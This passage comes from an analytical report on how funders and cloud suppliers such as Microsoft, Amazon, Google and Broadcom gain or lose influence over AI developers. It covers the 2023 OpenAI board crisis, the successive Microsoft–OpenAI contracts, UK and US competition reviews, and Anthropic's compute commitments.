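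There is more direct evidence for the staff's threat. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives met the board after the dismissal and told it the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner replied to the effect that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly have said so, because they have a duty to shareholders. OpenAI's board was harder to threaten because a charity's directors could in principle accept the loss of the business.

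Sutskever disagreed with Toner at the time and changed sides. Her remark angered the staff, who quoted it in their letter, according to Money Central. While looking for a way to manage without Altman, the board had talked to Anthropic about a merger. Drew, a reporter for The Information, wrote that Sutskever testified that Anthropic was initially excited by the idea. The merger might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, but the talks failed.

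If the employees had stayed, the board could probably have kept Shear. No investor could remove a director, and Microsoft had said publicly that it would work with Shear. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and nobody knows how many of the 745 signers would have left. Some may have signed out of loyalty, to protect the share sale, or because their colleagues had. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

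Another explanation is that the board lost because it never explained itself. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and the firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 has three findings that bear on this:

1. The old board acted within its broad discretion to dismiss Altman, although his conduct did not require it.
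2. It acted after a loss of trust in him, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.
3. It rushed, gave important partners no notice, held no full inquiry and did not expect to destabilise the company.

OpenAI published only this summary of the review, which was commissioned by a board Altman had helped to choose. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). So they still believed they had good grounds for removing him.

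The board had evidence it could have shown the staff. For example, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but she signed the letter calling for Altman's return. If the board could not keep her support, it had little chance of winning over employees who had seen none of the evidence.

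A fuller explanation from the board might have divided the staff, but it might also have backfired. Sutskever admitted he had relied on Murati for some of the accusations and had not checked them with the other people involved. Employees who expected to sell shares also had a financial reason to doubt the board. The directors' silence probably made their defeat quicker and more complete, but they might have lost anyway.

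The board's position was already weak before it dismissed Altman. McCauley and Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. The board had formal authority over Altman but little real authority over the company, because he and his managers knew far more about it. Employees were used to following the managers, and a sudden order from directors they rarely saw did not change that.

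Other investors probably had the least direct influence. Thrive and the venture capital firms Sequoia and Tiger Global reportedly wanted Altman back, but none of them could outvote the board. Thrive's main leverage was that it could cancel the share purchase, which would hurt the employees far more than the directors, who didn't need the sale to stay in office. Without Thrive's offer, the staff would have had less cash at risk that month, but many would still have had reason to sign the letter because they owned shares in a company that seemed about to lose its leaders.

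### Who chose the new directors

Microsoft may have had more influence over the new board than over Altman's return. On 21 November, while negotiating with the old board, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. GeekWire published many of the names after the court released an unredacted version of the messages.

| Candidate | Microsoft's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
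| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Scott and Nadella opposed her | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him, Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Larry Summers | Smith called him too risky | Joined in November 2023 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Scott and Nadella approved | Did not join |

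Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said outside court that Nadella had confirmed he personally vetted and approved the new directors. Nadella himself said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Microsoft was a defendant, so he had a reason to play down his role.

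Neither account fits the results well. Microsoft's executives suggested at least eleven people, and only Desmond-Hellmann is known to have joined. Smith's objection to Summers failed, although Altman asked whether Microsoft could live with the choice. Microsoft's objections to Greene and Gordon may have succeeded, but most of the people discussed did not become directors, so Greene and Gordon might have been left out anyway. Altman's question is the best sign of Microsoft's influence, because it suggests he wanted the company's agreement even where he did not need it.

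The departing directors also kept some influence. Microsoft and the staff could make it hard for them to stay, but only the directors could lawfully hand over control, so Altman had to negotiate with them. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman returned to the company without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Altman was off the board only until March 2024, when he rejoined after WilmerHale finished its review.

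### The observer seat

On 20 November, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a larger part in governing OpenAI (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The new board then gave Microsoft an observer's seat, held by Microsoft executive Deannah Templeton. She could not have voted against another dismissal, but she might have given Microsoft enough warning to argue against it.

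Microsoft gained this right within weeks of the crisis, after supplying billions of dollars over four years without it. This suggests that the size of its contribution was not the only reason. OpenAI's new directors had seen during the crisis how much trouble an uninformed partner could cause and how easily Microsoft could hire their staff.

Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* that Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024 and that Apple abandoned a board role at the same time. According to a court order on Law360, Musk's complaint alleged that Microsoft left after competition regulators began to investigate the arrangement. Regulators may therefore have limited Microsoft's formal role more than OpenAI did. Microsoft lost little by leaving, because its regular contact with OpenAI was to continue.

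The dismissal also made Microsoft less willing to invest. Altman had asked Nadella for billions more in the autumn of 2023, and Nadella seemed open to it until the board acted, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Microsoft then held back, and OpenAI looked for money and computing elsewhere. Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024, far less than the $10 billion of 2023.

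Other investors told Altman that they did not want the non-profit's board to be able to endanger their money again, Fortune reported in 2025. This gave OpenAI a reason to reorganise that was separate from its need for larger sums. Because the board had used its formal authority once, investors wanted to weaken that authority, although the non-profit kept the right to appoint the directors.

### Getting the people and the technology without the company

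A funder can gain most of what makes a developer valuable without buying its shares. In a licence-and-hire deal, the funder pays the developer for the right to use its models and offers jobs to its staff. The developer's managers agree to the licence, and each employee decides whether to move. The shareholders still own the company, including the money from the licence, but few people remain to build its next model.

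In March 2024, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, and hired most of its staff, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. He took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products, and Inflection continued as a separate company under new management. Microsoft did not need a majority of Inflection's shares to do this, because the managers and most of the staff were willing.

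Microsoft could have done something similar to OpenAI in November 2023 without the board's consent. Albergotti reported that it already had rights to OpenAI's technology and could keep running the current models on its own servers if the partnership collapsed. It needed only the staff, and the board had no easy way to keep them because California, where OpenAI is based, voids most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

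Hart and Moore define ownership of an asset as the power to exclude people from it. That power gave OpenAI's board little leverage that week. The board could have shut the staff out of OpenAI's offices and its copies of the models, but Microsoft owned the servers and had its own access to the models. An employee who moved to Microsoft would therefore have lost much less than someone leaving a company with sole control of its technology.

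Such a deal still has drawbacks for the funder. A licence to existing models becomes less valuable as rivals release better ones, so most of the value is in the people. Microsoft estimated their cost at $25 billion, and they can leave again. Nadella testified that hiring the team was not his preferred outcome, but losing them to a competitor would have been worse.

The funder also depends on the employees' consent. Most of those who signed the letter wanted Altman back at OpenAI, with a job at Microsoft as their fallback. If they had sided with the board, Microsoft's new subsidiary would have had only Altman, Brockman and a handful of researchers.

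## Whether supplying the computing power brings lasting control

Microsoft could have carried on without OpenAI in November 2023 because it owned the servers and had rights to the models. Both advantages came from a contract that the companies signed in 2019 and have rewritten at least five times since. The revisions are a good test of whether a supplier's power lasts, because Microsoft started with nearly every advantage a cloud company could want.

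### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

The table lists the main things each company gained or kept at each stage. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and the API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Date | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exclusive cloud role, sole right to sell the technology, right to appoint a director | $1 billion |
| March 2021 | Kept the exclusive cloud role and the right to a director | $2 billion, right to sell its own products |
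| January 2023 | Contract to 2030, exclusive licence | $10 billion, new supercomputers, end of Microsoft's right to a director |
| January 2025 | Large new Azure order, first refusal on new capacity, API still only on Azure | Other suppliers, mainly for research and training |
| October 2025 | $250 billion of Azure purchases, licence to 2032, about 27% of the company | Approval of its reorganisation, end of first refusal |
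| April 2026 | Payments until 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, no more payments to OpenAI | Right to sell on any cloud, a cap on its payments |

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) obtained the early agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI while examining whether their partnership was a merger. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. The 2023 agreement did not include this right. Ten months later, the board dismissed Sam Altman without consulting Microsoft. One director could not have outvoted the other members, but would have had a good chance of hearing about the plan to dismiss him.

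The 2023 agreement also required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. OpenAI's demand for computing soon outgrew this arrangement. In January 2025 the companies replaced full exclusivity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI had to offer Microsoft any order for new capacity first, and could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, which allowed OpenAI to start the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI gained more from this change, but Microsoft got another large order and no longer had to build every data centre OpenAI wanted.

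Microsoft's leverage in October 2025 came less from supplying computing power than from OpenAI's need for its approval to reorganise. SoftBank could cut its investment in OpenAI by $20 billion if the reorganisation came too late. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the planned reorganisation to increase its influence. The CMA considered Microsoft's approval right an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

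OpenAI (2025) opened its announcement with Microsoft's support for the reorganisation, before giving the new terms. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which GeekWire called a significant concession in return for a guaranteed $250 billion in purchases. This was probably a good exchange for Microsoft, because it could withhold its approval only until OpenAI reorganised, while the purchases and the licence would last for years.

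Amazon, one of Microsoft's main cloud rivals, then agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it conditional. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over the deal. OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds, as Foley noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026). But Azure still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API products, so a lawsuit would presumably have depended on whether OpenAI could sell a particular product through Amazon without violating those rights.

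In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what they could have fought over, and both published the same terms (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI may now sell all its products on any cloud, but they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%. Press figures for the cap differ, and neither company's statement gives one.

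### The AGI clause

The April 2026 terms also settled a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had kept the exclusive rights to AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's other technology. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, Microsoft would have no claim on that system and would lose its exclusive position.

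OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had achieved AGI, but the threat was hard to carry out. There is no agreed way to measure AGI, so Microsoft could have challenged the declaration in court. A declaration would also have damaged OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its main supplier, which ran its servers.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would continue after AGI, but OpenAI's revenue payments would stop. If OpenAI earned $100 billion in a year, a 20% share would bring Microsoft $20 billion, so a great deal of money could have depended on the panel's decision. The April 2026 terms removed this incentive to declare AGI by making the payments independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft gained a more predictable income,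 while OpenAI lost the threat of ending payments by declaring AGI but gained the freedom to choose its cloud providers.

### Whether Microsoft lost its control or sold it

In 2019 Microsoft could stop OpenAI from using or selling through any other cloud. By 2026 it could not, although it had supplied far more money and computing power by then. This is strong evidence against the idea that control grows with the size of a contribution. The change fits better with the view that a funder's power comes from the developer's dependence on it, because OpenAI had found other investors and suppliers.

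But Microsoft may have wanted to give up some of its control. Exclusivity obliged it to keep up with OpenAI's fast-growing need for computing power. The October 2025 terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it no longer had to rely on OpenAI for the most advanced models. On this reading, Microsoft sold a right it valued less each year while OpenAI was willing to pay a high price for it. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI were worth about $135 billion by then, roughly ten times what it had invested.

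Both explanations are probably partly right. Microsoft had bargaining power throughout, but used most of it to secure revenue, licences and orders. Almost none of the published terms concern who runs OpenAI or how it tests its models.

### What makes a supplier hard to leave

Developers can find it hard to switch cloud companies even when their contracts allow it. FTC staff distinguished between the contractual and technical costs of switching.

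Spending commitments are the main contractual cost of switching cloud companies. Anthropic's first $4 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud, for example, reportedly ran for five years. A developer that switches before meeting its commitment pays twice for computing power. It may also have to stay if it wants the same cloud company to invest again. Fees for moving data out of a cloud add to the cost, especially because AI developers store enormous amounts of data.

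The technical difficulty of switching providers comes mostly from chips. Programs written for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's own software, which does not work on other companies' chips, and Amazon's chips need Amazon's software. A developer that switches chips has to rewrite the code that controls them. Moving between clouds is also slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure in July 2019, and a public code change suggests that it was still moving 17 months later.

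FTC staff also raised the scarcity of AI chips. In late 2023, some developers waited months to rent them from the large cloud providers, so switching to a rival supplier was not always practical.

The cloud company also learns a great deal from the partnership. According to documents the staff reviewed, at least one partnership involved exchanging employees, whom one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. One company also learned from its partner's future computing needs what kind of data centres to build.

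This information helps a cloud company more in bargaining than in influencing any single decision. A cloud company that learns to build good models can manage without the developer, which strengthens its position in the next negotiation but gives it less reason to care what the developer decides. The developer may worry more about a new competitor than about an interfering supplier, and one cloud company noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it.

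Switching costs are evidence that a supplier could put pressure on a developer. The FTC study didn't measure how large they were, and some have fallen since it came out. For instance, staff wrote in January 2025 that developers could get Google's chips only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic has since arranged to lease them through Broadcom, which produces them.

### How the UK authority measured influence

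British merger law recognises three levels of control over another company. The CMA defines them by their effect on the company's policy, meaning its strategic direction and commercial goals.

- Material influence is the ability to affect policy significantly, for example by vetoing proposals.
- De facto control is the ability to determine policy without having legal control.
- A controlling interest is full legal control, such as a majority of the votes.

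All three describe what a company can do, so a finding of material influence doesn't prove that a developer ever decided something differently because of its supplier.

The CMA opened its case on Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied even that, but in September 2024 it changed its position and described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name. OpenAI was seeking looser terms from Microsoft around that time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence.

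In March 2025, after considering three sources of influence, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence but not de facto control.

1. Investment. Microsoft had few formal rights over management but was in regular contact with OpenAI's leaders, and it had used its position as the largest funder to affect commercial policy. On the other hand, OpenAI had raised money from new investors and obtained a credit line from banks.
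2. Computing. Control of OpenAI's servers gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure". It had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.
3. Licences. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

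The abandoned collaboration is the closest the CMA's decision comes to showing that Microsoft changed one of OpenAI's choices. But the CMA did not publish Microsoft's answer, so it's unclear whether Microsoft refused, discouraged the idea or had nothing to do with its failure. The other company built its product on OpenAI's API instead, so OpenAI may have lost little.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that his executives and staff also played an important part.

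The decision has two limits. The CMA was too late to review the influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019, so it could ask only whether that influence had since become control. It also relied heavily on the looser computing terms of January 2025, which the companies announced while the investigation was open. Microsoft may have loosened them partly to satisfy the regulator, although OpenAI's need for more computing would be enough to explain the change. Some critics suspected that politics had influenced the decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. The CMA warned that its decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

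The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control under UK merger law. Google had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might have wanted different things. The two companies were often in contact, mostly about technical matters, but the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google. The supply and funding agreements did not require Google's consent to anything. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supply of computing power so that it would not depend on one company.

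The case of Amazon and Anthropic did not settle this question. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the companies' combined share of any UK market was below 25%, so the authority had no power to go further. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* mentions a right, missing from the full published text, for Amazon to hear first of any attempt to take over Anthropic and have time to make a counteroffer. This right could matter a great deal if Anthropic were for sale, but it does not let Amazon prevent a sale.

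### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic has since made much larger commitments to more suppliers. The figures below come from a confidential draft of its prospectus, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Spending | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
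| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Up to $84.5 billion by 2029 | Mostly cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion by May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares |

These add up to about $518 billion. The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 80% of the total, and Anthropic must pay nearly all of that whether or not it needs the capacity.

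Anthropic's total commitments have grown since September. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reported that Anthropic and SpaceX extended their deals to as much as $120.5 billion. A $63 billion arrangement for Broadcom equipment followed in October. By November, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion through 2045, nearly all of it for compute. Published totals differ because some include deals that Anthropic can cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that one version of the prospectus blacked out the combined figure.

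Having several suppliers protects Anthropic from a sudden demand by any one of them. If Google threatened to withhold servers over a decision it disliked, Anthropic could move some of its work to Amazon's chips or to Nvidia's. It has built software that divides work among four kinds of chip, which reduces the technical difficulty of switching that worried FTC staff. The long contracts also bind the suppliers.

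The same contracts make it very expensive for Anthropic to leave. If it stopped using Google's cloud in 2027 after a quarrel, it would still owe Google the rest of the $111.1 billion and would have to pay another company for replacement servers. A developer with six suppliers may therefore be able to survive losing one, yet be unable to afford to leave one by choice. Suppliers that know this risk little by being difficult about prices or service, as long as they keep to the contract.

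Commitments on this scale also turn suppliers into creditors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, and it will be able to pay if sales keep growing quickly. If growth stops, it will have to ask its suppliers for better terms.

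UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest on the notes that cover part of its rent rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. At a market price of $83 a share, the full $42 billion of notes would become about 595 million shares, compared with 506 million without the discount. Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares, so Broadcom would own between 4% and 5% of the company, or about 8% if the share price had halved.

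This resembles Aghion and Bolton's model, in which an investor takes control when a company does badly, except that Broadcom gets more money and shares instead of control. Anthropic has usually given its business partners shares without general votes, and the founders would still hold most of the general votes. Broadcom would gain a say only if Anthropic needed a further concession, such as a delay in paying rent, and Broadcom attached conditions to it.

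Several creditors may be easier for Anthropic to resist than one, because their interests differ. Amazon and Google compete, so each would object if Anthropic gave the other special treatment. But several creditors are harder to satisfy in a crisis. A creditor that refuses to reduce its claim while the others reduce theirs will collect more, so each has a reason to hold out. Using several suppliers therefore gives Anthropic more freedom while it is growing, but could leave it with fewer options if it runs short of cash.

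Anthropic evidently thinks its dependence is still too high. It told investors that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and pays other companies for buildings, electricity and operations. This reduces its reliance on suppliers that sell competing models but not its debt, since the five-year leases come to $125.2 billion before interest.

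### Suppliers depend on developers too

In early 2026 OpenAI accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of work ordered but not yet delivered. If OpenAI failed or stopped paying, Microsoft would lose those orders, and its shares in OpenAI would lose much of their value. Carrying out a threat to cut OpenAI off would therefore be costly for Microsoft.

While chips are scarce, Microsoft depends on OpenAI less than the backlog suggests, because it could rent the servers to other customers. But if a collapse in demand for AI made OpenAI stop paying, other customers would be leaving too, and Microsoft would lose that option.

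Broadcom's position is similar, because it backs the debt that pays for Anthropic's equipment. Under the $63 billion deal, if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. If $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $23.5 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thought Google-designed chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers use them.

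A supplier with this much at stake is less likely to end the relationship over a dispute, but it also has a stronger reason to care what the developer does. Microsoft might tolerate OpenAI's decisions because it needs OpenAI as a customer, or it might press harder on any decision that could reduce OpenAI's revenue. When a supplier and a developer depend on each other, open threats become less likely and private persuasion, which leaves little evidence, becomes more likely.

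### Safety tests and model releases

Neither the FTC report nor the CMA's published decisions document a case in which a cloud supplier changed a developer's safety tests, or made it release or withhold a model on safety grounds. This is only modest evidence that no such case occurred, because both authorities removed confidential passages and neither was looking for safety decisions.

There is better evidence that suppliers affect where and when developers release models. For nearly six years, Azure's exclusive rights limited where OpenAI could offer its API. The rule about launching on the partner's cloud, which FTC staff found in at least one partnership, also affected timing. These terms protect the supplier's sales and would not delay a dangerous model any longer than a harmless one.

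The most relevant case concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Publishing one is partly a safety decision, because the developer can't take it back. In October 2025 OpenAI said it could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which implies that its contract with Microsoft had restricted such releases. The restriction can't have been absolute, since OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August. There is no public evidence that Microsoft ever refused permission for one. A company with an exclusive licence would also want to limit free copies whether or not they were dangerous.

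Microsoft had some part in safety reviews through a committee it ran with OpenAI. But the two companies are not known to have disagreed over a model. The known dispute about the committee was over whether Altman had told OpenAI's board the truth about what the committee had approved.

Large computing bills may affect a developer's safety decisions even if no supplier asks for a change. Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to pay at least $11 billion a year on average, which gives it a strong reason to release products that bring in money. This pressure comes from the size of the commitment, which Anthropic's managers chose to make, and would be the same if Amazon had no interest in Anthropic's models. It therefore doesn't give Amazon a say in Anthropic's decisions.
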